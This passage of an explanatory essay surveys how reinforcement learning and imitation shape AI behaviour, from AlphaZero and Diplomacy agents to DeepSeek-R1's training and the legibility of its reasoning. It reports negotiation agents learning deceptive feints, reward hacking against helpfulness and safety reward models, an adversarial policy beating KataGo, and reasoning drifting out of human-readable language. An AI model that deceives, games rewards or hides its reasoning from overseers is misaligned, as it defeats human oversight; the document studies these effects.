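
for many such pairs, while keeping the sum of the absolute values of its entries as small as possible. This leaves most entries at zero, so the concept depends on only a few features of the network.

Many directions will satisfy such a condition without meaning much, so each candidate had to pass two tests. In the first, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept only if this student then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. In the second, they tested for novelty by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept concepts that could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games. Most candidates failed one of the tests.

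Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. The positions often called for quiet moves or sacrifices that went against the players' usual principles.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each player had only about a dozen puzzles per stage, so six points is roughly one extra puzzle, and there was no control group to show how much the players would have improved from practice alone. The study also measured whether players found the move, which is easier than explaining why it works. The first test had already removed concepts that a student network couldn't learn from examples, so the study provides little evidence about the concepts that were hardest to teach.

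Evidence from Go suggests that people can learn from such programs on a larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the quality of the moves improved noticeably, and players made more moves that were new for the position. Some of this may be memorization, but the novel moves also improved, which suggests that the players learned more than a list of openings.

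In both games, people had strong advantages as students. They already knew the rules and the goal, they could see every move, and they could use a program to check what would happen if they played a different move. A person trying to learn the private concepts of a general-purpose agent might have none of these advantages.

### Diplomacy, where other players matter

Self-play worked much less well in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A single unit can rarely take a defended territory, so players need support from one another. In the "no-press" version, which most of this research uses, they can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

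Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant, France against Austria. In the full seven-player game, one DORA played against six copies of an agent that had learned from human games, and it scored less than the one-seventh share it would have earned among equals. But the human-based agent did much worse than that when it played alone against six DORAs. Each kind of agent had learned a way of playing that depended on the other players playing the same way.

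A simple example shows how this can happen. Two players want to attack a neighbor together, either from the north or from the south. They can't talk, and the attack succeeds, for a reward of 1, only if both choose the same side. An agent that always chooses the south earns 1 every time it plays with a copy of itself, and so does an agent that always chooses the north, so self-play from a random start could settle on either. If people choose the north 90% of the time, the north agent will succeed with a human partner in 90% of games and the south agent in 10%, but the rewards in self-play don't reveal this difference.

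Making an attack from the south more valuable doesn't help. If a joint attack from there were worth 1.2, an agent trained by self-play would have a good reason to choose it, but would still average only 0.12 with a human partner, compared with 0.9 for attacking from the north. The best strategy depends on what other people will do, which the agent can learn only from human data or experience with people.

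Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their algorithm, piKL, searches for good moves but penalizes departures from a network that imitates human players. It works toward a choice of the same form as the KL-regularized optimum in the worked example, with human play as the reference. In the two-sided attack, with *b* = 0.5 and a human partner, the odds of choosing the north become 9 × *e*<sup>0.8/0.5</sup>, or about 45 to 1. The agent follows the human convention more reliably than people do because it is rewarded for choosing correctly.

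In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better. In chess and Go, a penalty like piKL's produced programs that were stronger than imitators and predicted human moves more accurately. Imitation and reward need not conflict, at least when the penalty is moderate. Human players are trying to win, so a little search can make an imitator more humanlike by correcting its blunders.

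In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built the penalty for departing from human play into self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, also allowed for some opponents sticking closely to human habits and others calculating more. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on an Elo-style rating. The reference for the penalty stayed fixed on human play throughout training. If it had been periodically reset to the latest version of the agent, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the agents could have gradually drifted to conventions of their own.

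### Why Go needs no shared conventions

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can ignore human conventions. According to game theory, each side has a strategy that secures at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anyone, even an opponent whose habits are unfamiliar. Go is too large for anyone to compute such a strategy, but self-play can approach one. An unexpected move by an opponent is either a good move or one that helps the player facing it.

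That guarantee fails when a game has more than two players or requires cooperation. In these games, several conventions may be stable, and a player who follows one will do badly among players who follow another. This explains why the same kind of training succeeded in two-player Diplomacy but failed in the seven-player game.

Even in Go, the guarantee applies to the ideal strategy, not to what a network has learned. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program that had learned mainly by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. One successful tactic was to surround a ring-shaped group of stones, a position KataGo misjudged. A strong human amateur learned this tactic and used it without a computer's help. KataGo had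 played millions of games, but all of them were against itself, so it had rarely met such positions and had little chance to learn how to judge them.

A language model's reasoning can resemble either Go or Diplomacy. A model rewarded only for getting the right answer to 36 + 59 is like a Go player, because nobody else has to understand its notes. When a person checks those notes, the person and the model need to use words in the same way, just as partners in Diplomacy need to attack on the same side. But the model's reward doesn't depend on whether it uses words the way the person does.

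### Negotiators that drifted from English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook had already shown what can happen to language in this situation. In *Deal or No Deal?*, they built agents that negotiated in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each item was worth different points to each side, and neither side knew the other's values. The agents first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, then learned by RL, with the points they won as the reward.

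When RL updated both agents, their messages stopped resembling human language. Newspapers printed excerpts in which the agents repeated phrases such as "to me" many times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told *Fast Company* that in such a code, saying "the" five times could mean wanting five copies of an item. Only the two agents had to understand the messages, and because both were changing at once, they could settle on new usages together.

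The researchers then stopped updating one of the agents, so that the other had to keep negotiating with a partner that had learned its English from people. They also added a supervised update on the human dialogues after every four RL updates. The agents then kept to English, although the paper doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Being intelligible to the fixed partner helped the learning agent earn reward, and the supervised updates trained it to use English whether or not that helped.

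The RL agent scored about 7 points per negotiation to its fixed partner's 4. Against people, it did no better than the agent trained only by imitation, because its stubborn bargaining left more negotiations without a deal. It still used human words, but it had adapted its tactics to a partner that gave in more easily than people do. The agents also learned to write readable but misleading messages, feigning interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession.

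## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1: what the supervised examples changed

The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero became hard to read, a problem much like the Facebook negotiators' drift from English. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed it, then built DeepSeek-R1 from the same pretrained model, this time with supervised examples of readable reasoning. The two models are the best-documented pair of this kind. But DeepSeek changed many things between them, so a smaller experiment in which it changed a single reward is better evidence about what keeps reasoning readable.

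### R1-Zero: reward for the answer alone

Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a short template to prompt the base model to reason and then answer, and trained it with GRPO for 10,400 steps. Besides the mathematics questions, the training set covered competition programming (17,000 problems, plus 8,000 bugs to fix), multiple-choice science (22,000) and logic (15,000), all in English or Chinese. Code had to pass a set of tests. The model earned equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for correctly using the tags around its reasoning.

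*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues for leaving out worked solutions partly because the ones people write down often omit reflection and checking. A textbook solution to 36 + 59 takes three lines and doesn't show someone writing 85, noticing that 30 + 50 is already 80 and that 6 + 9 is more than 10, and going back for the carry. A model that imitates the textbook therefore gets no practice at catching mistakes.

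*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied RL without demonstrations to a range of open models, offers some support for this claim. It found that starting from ordinary supervised fine-tuning may limit the development of advanced reasoning behaviors. Comparing R1-Zero with R1 can't test the claim, though, because R1's first examples came from R1-Zero and not from human solutions.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the January 2025 preprint gave the final score as 71%. The average human competitor scores about 38%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

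The reasoning also changed. The DeepSeek team counted ten "reflective" words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that their use rose five- to sevenfold over the course of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The team takes this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

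The counts are weaker evidence of increased reflection than they seem. The list includes "but" and "however", which people use for many purposes besides reflection. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, and longer answers contain more of these words even if the model reflects at the same rate. At step 8,200, close to when the use of "wait" rose sharply, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both accuracy and length to that change.

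Some of the reflection was there before RL began. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base. The base model already wrote "Aha!" and reminders to check for errors. In the middle of a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking." Human text outside textbooks evidently contains plenty of thinking aloud. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. This fits Byrnes's view that models learn reasoning steps from human text and learn from RL when to use them, although R1-Zero may not always have used them at times when they helped.

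Liu and colleagues also found a possible mechanical reason for longer answers. Many implementations of GRPO divide an answer's total update by its number of tokens, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.001 when the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.0001 when it is 10,000. In their experiments, removing this division stopped wrong answers from continually growing longer. The formula in DeepSeek's *Nature* paper doesn't include the division, so it is unclear how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers this explains.

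### How DeepSeek made the first supervised examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at most things besides reasoning. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, while the base model it was trained from scored 58.6%.

For R1, the team therefore began with a few thousand supervised examples, which it calls cold-start data. According to the supplement to the paper by Guo and colleagues, most of the reasoning in these examples came from R1-Zero. The team gave R1-Zero thousands of varied problems, collected several attempts at each, and kept those that reached the right answer in a readable format. It used rules to discard text that repeated itself or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the remaining reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the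 same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot model, translated any reasoning that was not in the language of the question. It also wrote a clean solution to follow the reasoning, under instructions to add no new steps.

In an invented example, R1-Zero's working for 36 + 59 reads "6+9=15, 进1, 3+5+1=9, 95", where the Chinese means "carry 1". The restyled version might read, "I need to add 36 and 59. I'll start with the units: 6 + 9 is 15, so I write 5 and carry 1." Both use the same strategy, but the restyled version has a different voice, and a reader of English can follow all of it.

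R1's humanlike manner comes largely from this rewriting. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". The team chose this style mainly for commercial reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The team acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that R1's vivid reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence. The referees had pressed the team on this point, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after peer review.

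R1 imitates R1-Zero's reasoning after people and another model edited it to sound human. The edited text differs from what R1-Zero wrote while working out its answer. A model that imitates this text learns to write a plausible account of how to solve a problem, but may or may not rely on such an account when it solves new problems.

### From the first examples to DeepSeek-R1

R1's training had four stages, and the team named the model at the end of each of the first three.

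1. Supervised fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3-Base on the cold-start data produced Dev1.
2. RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language, produced Dev2.
3. The team sampled new solutions from Dev2, kept the correct and readable ones, and added examples of writing, translation and other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on these 804,745 examples produced Dev3.
4. A second round of RL, lasting 1,700 steps, produced R1. In the last 400 steps, the team added reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. It stopped there because longer training on such rewards led to reward hacking.

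The third stage fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh instead of continuing from Dev2, so R1 did not inherit the changes that RL had made to Dev2's weights. What Dev2 had learned reached R1 only through the fine-tuning text, which came to about 4.3 billion tokens including the other examples. The final model is therefore a base model that learned to imitate a large amount of selected reasoning and then had about a sixth as many RL steps as R1-Zero, although R1 is usually described as a product of RL.

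| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
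| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which the team attributes to the small number of cold-start examples. Dev1 was the base model trained on a few thousand examples, so the gap doesn't show that imitation damaged a good reasoner. Imitation alone raised the score about 70% of the way from the base model's to R1-Zero's final one. This was possible only because RL on R1-Zero had already produced good reasoning to copy.

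Dev3 did slightly better than Dev2 on AIME, although it had imitated Dev2's reasoning. This is probably partly because the team had discarded Dev2's wrong answers. Training on the remaining examples pushes a model toward what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the original with its failures removed. Dev3 learned by imitation, but from examples selected using a reward for correct answers.

The final R1 scored much higher than R1-Zero in programming, instruction following and conversation, and about the same on AIME. R1-Zero scored 4 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 9 points higher on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, and both differences are statistically significant. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered R1's scores on these two tests, as the third view would predict, or R1-Zero may have benefited from its longer RL run and higher length limit. The published scores aren't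 enough to distinguish between these explanations.

R1's training record is more informative about legibility than its final scores are. The team fine-tuned the model on tidy examples and rewarded it for staying in one language, but reports that Dev2's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". Before the third stage, the team had to filter out mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code. Language mixing often returned in the second round of RL, especially when the prompts were in several languages, so the team kept the language reward to control it. R1's readability is poor evidence that reasoning stays readable by itself when RL starts from human text, because DeepSeek had to keep restoring it.

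### What the language reward cost

The language reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The team adds this reward directly to the others. A chain of thought with a tenth of its words in the wrong language lowers the total by 0.1. A correct answer adds 1, so that much language mixing increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

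Guo and colleagues measured the effect of this reward by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. This 7-billion-parameter model had learned to reason by imitating R1's examples. Its language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 steps of RL without the reward, but held steady with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward.

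This result bears on 1a3orn and nostalgebrist's hypothesis that a model mostly keeps the style it had when RL began. The 7B model's supervised examples excluded mixed-language reasoning, but it still drifted toward mixing languages during RL. The plot of language consistency runs only from 0.86 to 1, so the drift was modest, and the great majority of words stayed in the right language even without the consistency reward. Starting with reasoning in one language may slow the drift without preventing it.

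The experiment also suggests that keeping the text in one language lowers performance only slightly, but the team tested only one small model, and the result may not hold for a model a hundred times larger. The reward is based on word counts, not on what the words mean, whether the steps are correct, or whether the explanation is clear. A model could therefore earn the full reward with fluent English in which "carry" had come to mean something else.

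The team attributes the language mixing to the base model's training data, which were mostly English and Chinese. That explains which languages appeared, but not why RL made the mixing worse. The mixing could have increased by chance, or because mixed answers were more often correct and RL therefore reinforced them. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found signs of the second cause. It followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also distilled from R1, through a GRPO run and tested saved copies on English mathematics problems. Its measure of mixing rose from 25% to 100%. Within groups of attempts at the same question, answers that switched languages scored higher on average than answers that didn't, so GRPO reinforced the switching.

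If switching languages helped the model reason, DeepSeek's language reward should have lowered mathematics scores, but it had no clear effect on them. The benefit may be small, or the model may find another way to get it. Answers that mix languages might also score higher for some unrelated reason. A direct test would translate only the foreign words in a chain of thought and let the model finish from there.

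### Copying a reasoner or practicing alone

DeepSeek also compared imitation with RL on a mid-sized model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science, without demonstrations. It trained another using only supervised fine-tuning on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
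|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without demonstrations | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better on every test and used far less computing power, not counting what was used to train the larger model. The team concludes that imitating a stronger model is the efficient choice for small models, but that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

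The result supports Byrnes's point that imitation can supply abilities that RL fails to draw out of the same network. But it also supports the advocates of experience, because the 32B model copied its reasoning from a much larger model that had itself learned through RL, not from a collection of human solutions. According to the supplement, small models trained on a strong model's outputs did consistently better than models trained directly on human-written data.

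RL without demonstrations also depended heavily on the base model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. RL later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got further with RL after extra pretraining on mathematics. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, also says that DeepSeek needed a base model that could already make decent guesses.

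### Whether R1-Zero was really incoherent

In *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), ARC Prize tested both models on ARC-AGI-1, puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. R1-Zero solved 14% using an average of 11,000 tokens per puzzle, and R1 solved about 15% using 6,000. Unlike those who found R1-Zero hard to read, ARC Prize saw "little to no evidence of incoherence" in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that a model doesn't need supervised examples to reason accurately and legibly in areas where answers are easy to verify. In its view, supervised examples help mainly to extend reasoning to other areas.

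The near-tie in scores suggests that the supervised examples added little problem-solving ability on unfamiliar puzzles. The claim about legibility has weaker support, because ARC Prize reports an impression and gives no method of scoring coherence. R1-Zero also got 86% of the puzzles wrong, so even if every line was readable, that would do little to show that its reasoning was accurate.

Still, the observation is useful evidence that reward without demonstrations need not produce gibberish. DeepSeek reported poor readability and languages mixed "occasionally", while ARC Prize saw almost none of this on a narrow set of puzzles, so R1-Zero's readability probably varied with the task. Its output was close enough to ordinary text that DeepSeek could turn thousands of its solutions into training examples by selecting and restyling them.

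### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

The differences between R1-Zero and R1 can't be attributed to supervised reasoning examples alone. R1's training also included a language reward, 200,000 examples of tasks other than reasoning, rewards for helpfulness and safety, a lower maximum output length and a restart from the base model. The safety reward scored the reasoning text as well as the answer. Dev2 is a better match for R1-Zero, since both are DeepSeek-V3-Base plus reasoning RL. But Dev2 added both cold-start examples and the language reward, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

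The base model had also seen human reasoning and answers written by OpenAI's models, which is a separate problem. Some researchers at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 on such answers. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek denied this to the referees but has not published its training data. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not rule it out completely, but thought that other labs' replications showed the training method worked well enough without it. DeepSeek's run on Qwen2-Math-7B supports his view. Alibaba released that base model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have imitated the output of reasoning models, although it had certainly imitated people.

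Many replications have a similar problem because they use Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Liu and colleagues found that the mathematical versions of these models scored about 60% higher when given only a question than when given four worked examples first, which is odd for a model trained only to continue text. They suspect that Alibaba included paired questions and answers in pretraining. If so, the models had already received something like supervised fine-tuning, and RL on them is not really RL without demonstrations. DeepSeek-V3-Base behaved much more like a pure text predictor.

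*Olmo 3* (2025) applies RL directly to a base model whose pretraining data are public, using questions that its developers checked for overlap with those data. The base model has still been trained on human reasoning, but researchers can search the text it was trained on. For example, they could count how often "wait" introduces a correction in that text before attributing the same pattern in the model's output to RL.

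With such a base, researchers could repeat the RL with the same questions, rewards, length limits and number of steps, and change only the examples that come before it. One copy would get no examples, a second polished human solutions, and a third transcripts of people thinking aloud, mistakes included. A fourth would get the model's own correct solutions as written, and a fifth those same solutions restyled the way DeepSeek restyled R1-Zero's. Comparing the fourth and fifth copies would isolate the effect of style, because the strategies would be identical. Comparing the second and third would test DeepSeek's claim that human solutions hold a model back by leaving out reflection. Researchers would also need to run each version with and without the language reward, and repeat the runs to separate selection from chance.

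This would be expensive but feasible at DeepSeek's scale. The company estimates that R1-Zero's RL cost about $202,000 in rented computing time, so five runs of that size would cost about $1 million, and the full design with twins and repeats would cost several times that. A smaller model would cost much less, provided it guessed correctly often enough for RL to work.

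## Does reinforcement learning find strategies that imitation did not supply?

RL could have produced R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME by making the model more likely to write good solutions it was already capable of, or by leading it to solutions it could not have written before. If RL only changes how often a model uses the strategies it learned by imitation, people should recognize most of what the model does afterwards, because most of those strategies came from human text. If RL finds new strategies, people may not be able to follow them, even when the text is readable.

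### Giving the base model more tries

The usual test compares a model before and after RL on pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If the base model matches the RL-trained model when *k* is large enough, RL apparently only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Yue and colleagues ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to the summary in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026), the base models eventually overtook their RL-trained versions as *k* grew. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second, because it now always tries an approach that fails there. RL has raised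 the average success rate from 10% to 45%. But with seven attempts per problem, the base model solves 52% of the problems on average, and the RL-trained model solves only 50%.

A base model can also catch up by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. A high pass@k therefore doesn't prove that the base model had a sound method.

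On long problems, the test can err in the opposite direction. In the earlier 20-step example, raising the success rate per step from 10% to 95% increased the model's chance of solving the whole problem from almost zero to 36%, without any new kind of step. Even a base model that gets each step right 70% of the time would solve such a problem only about once in 1,250 attempts. A researcher who sampled 100 attempts would probably see no successes and might conclude that RL had taught the model something entirely new.

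In *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025), researchers at Nvidia ran RL for an unusually long time and found tasks that the trained model solved but the starting model never did. They concluded that RL can discover solution paths absent from the base model, given enough training on unfamiliar tasks. That may be right, but the starting model could have failed every attempt either because it lacked an idea or because the task required a long chain of familiar steps, which is why Byrnes doubts the conclusion. ProRL also started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it tested RL on top of a great deal of imitated reasoning.

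A better test would give the base model the first part of a correct solution and measure how often it writes the next step. If it does so 10% of the time at every step, RL only had to make familiar steps reliable. If the probability at one step is one in a billion, RL probably found a step that imitation did not supply.

### Removing routes and adding them

Matsutani and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from four related models on a set of competition problems, grouped solutions with similar wording, and counted the groups. The table gives the average number of groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters, first for correct solutions, then for incorrect ones.

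| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| Base + RL | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| Base + distillation from R1 | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| Base + distillation + RL | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

RL removed many wrong routes and usually some correct ones, while distillation added correct ones. The last row shows the ProRL model. It used far fewer correct routes on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 than the distilled model it started from, and about the same number on AIME 2024. However, these were ordinary mathematics contests, and ProRL's claim was about unfamiliar tasks.

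The counts depend on shared strings of characters, so the same strategy in different words may count twice. A model that answers correctly more often also has more correct solutions to group, which inflates the figures for distillation. This bias can't explain why the count fell under RL, because RL also makes correct answers more common, which should raise the count. The strategies that distillation added came from R1, so they were new only to the small model.

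This pattern fits the interpretability work by Neel Nanda and coauthors that Byrnes cites, in which distillation added mechanisms and RL mainly coordinated existing ones. For example, a base model may be able to recheck a sum but rarely do so at the right moment. RL can improve the timing without changing how the model checks. A much longer RL run could change the mechanisms too.

### When a rare demonstration is enough

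A jump in accuracy can look like a new ability even when the model has already imitated every step. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) controlled all the demonstrations. The task, called parity, was to find the product of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. Some training examples gave only the numbers and the answer. Others also gave the running products, so −1, 1, −1 would be followed by −1, −1, 1. Each running product depends only on the previous one and one new number, so a network learns them easily. Researchers believe that the number of examples needed to learn to give the answer directly grows exponentially with the length of the list.

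A small transformer trained on data in which a quarter of the examples showed the running products still did no better than chance after more than ten million examples, when it always chose its most probable token. But it had learned to write out the running products, and when it sampled its tokens at random, it did so in about a quarter of its attempts, the same share as in the training data.

The model didn't write out the running products by default because both kinds of training example can begin the same way. Let *c* be the share of examples that show the running products. These always start by repeating the first number, and examples that give only the answer start with that same number half the time. After the model writes that number, the odds that more products follow are *c* to (1 − *c*)/2, so by default it continues only if *c* is greater than 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues found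 a threshold at about 1/3 in their experiments and proved it for a simplified model.

An outcome reward favors the written method because that method is always right, while a bare guess is right half the time. If training kept the correct attempts and imitated them, the odds of written products to bare guesses would double each round, going from 1:3 to 2:3 after the first, which already puts the written method above the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% soon after RL began, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. When RL started too early in pretraining, answers could get longer without becoming correct, presumably because the model had not yet learned the steps.

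RL replaced this model's unexplained guess with a calculation that anyone can check, but the training data already contained the whole method. The paper similarly assumes that internet text includes correct demonstrations of even very hard tasks, though perhaps only rarely. The experiment can't show what RL does when the training data lacks such demonstrations.

### Chess with a known history

It is hard to know what pretraining supplied to an ordinary language model, because nobody can read trillions of tokens. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by using chess for the whole training process. They describe earlier findings as conflicting. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly strengthens what a base model already prefers, Yuan and colleagues that it combines old skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues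 that it does either, depending on the problem.

The researchers first trained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They removed every game containing a position they later used as a puzzle, so the training data included no human answers to the puzzles. The models had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and each move took four: the piece, its starting square, its destination square, and a marker for special cases such as check.

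Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason in chess moves. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue. The researchers merged these into a tree and wrote it out one branch at a time, then gave the best continuation as the answer. The reasoning contained no English, but a chess player could read it. Most of it came from a model that had learned by imitating people, although a chess engine, Stockfish, could determine which continuation was best.

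Finally, the models were trained with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. They received a reward of 1 only if they found every move of the solution, and the reasoning itself was not scored.

Shen and colleagues examined how RL changed the probabilities of individual moves in a model with 50 million parameters. For each test puzzle, they sampled 128 reasoning traces and averaged the probability of each legal move across them. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from outside the top three that had started below 5%. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves but left the correct one low, and RL then made the correct move the most likely.

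RL also reinforced wrong moves more often on hard puzzles. That helps explain why single-attempt accuracy kept improving while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Using computing power for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount for RL.

### Reweighting is more than sharpening

These results rule out the simplest account, in which RL just makes a model more confident in its existing preferences. Confidence of that kind would raise every probability to the same power and rescale:

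$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)^{\alpha}$$

With α above 1, likely moves become more probable relative to unlikely ones. If one move is 20 times as probable as another and α is 1.35, it becomes about 57 times as probable. A rare correct move would become even less probable relative to a popular wrong one. After 750 steps, the best single value of α was 1.35, but applying it removed only 17% of the divergence between the model's move probabilities before and after RL.

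Reweighting by reward remains a possible explanation, because it can make a rare strategy common. In the worked example of the three ways to add, it raised the opaque method from 1% of attempts to 83%. Shen and colleagues describe the moves as "nearly absent", but a move with a probability of 5% is still within the model's reach. The researchers sampled eight attempts per puzzle during training, so even a move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in about 28% of those sets of eight, although the model would also need to find the rest of the solution.

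But the models' moves improved in positions they had never trained on, so RL must have taught them something that carried over. In their reasoning traces after RL, the models considered more branches, proposed better moves for both sides, and more often chose the best move they had considered. They did not search more deeply, and still struggled to find lines of more than five moves. RL seems to have helped them make better use of a search procedure they had learned from examples, much as Nanda and coauthors would predict, and there is no sign that they found a new way to play chess.

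The traces also became less orderly. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the models to finish one branch before starting the next, but after RL they returned to earlier lines more often. The proposed moves still improved by Stockfish's ranking, so the tokens in the reasoning evidently still stood for real moves. But *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports another chess experiment, which found that RL could produce reasoning that contradicted the chosen move.

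### How far the starting point limits RL

Shen and colleagues found that, over the range they tested, the quality of pretraining mattered more as RL continued. It should have mattered less if RL were a rich source of strategies in its own right. They ran 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, then measured success on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. A lower pretraining loss predicted better performance after RL, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the computing power for RL increased. Models that had seen more human games also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in RL, so the models that started out weaker fell further behind.

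Only the models with 20 million parameters trained long enough for their maximum success rates to be estimated. These estimates ranged from 12% to 47%. All ten models had the same architecture, so the difference came from how much human play they had imitated in pretraining.

AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, needed no human games, but its search gave it a better move to imitate at every turn. Shen's models had no separate search program and received only one reward per puzzle. Their dependence on pretraining may therefore be specific to this kind of RL, and stronger methods could reduce it.

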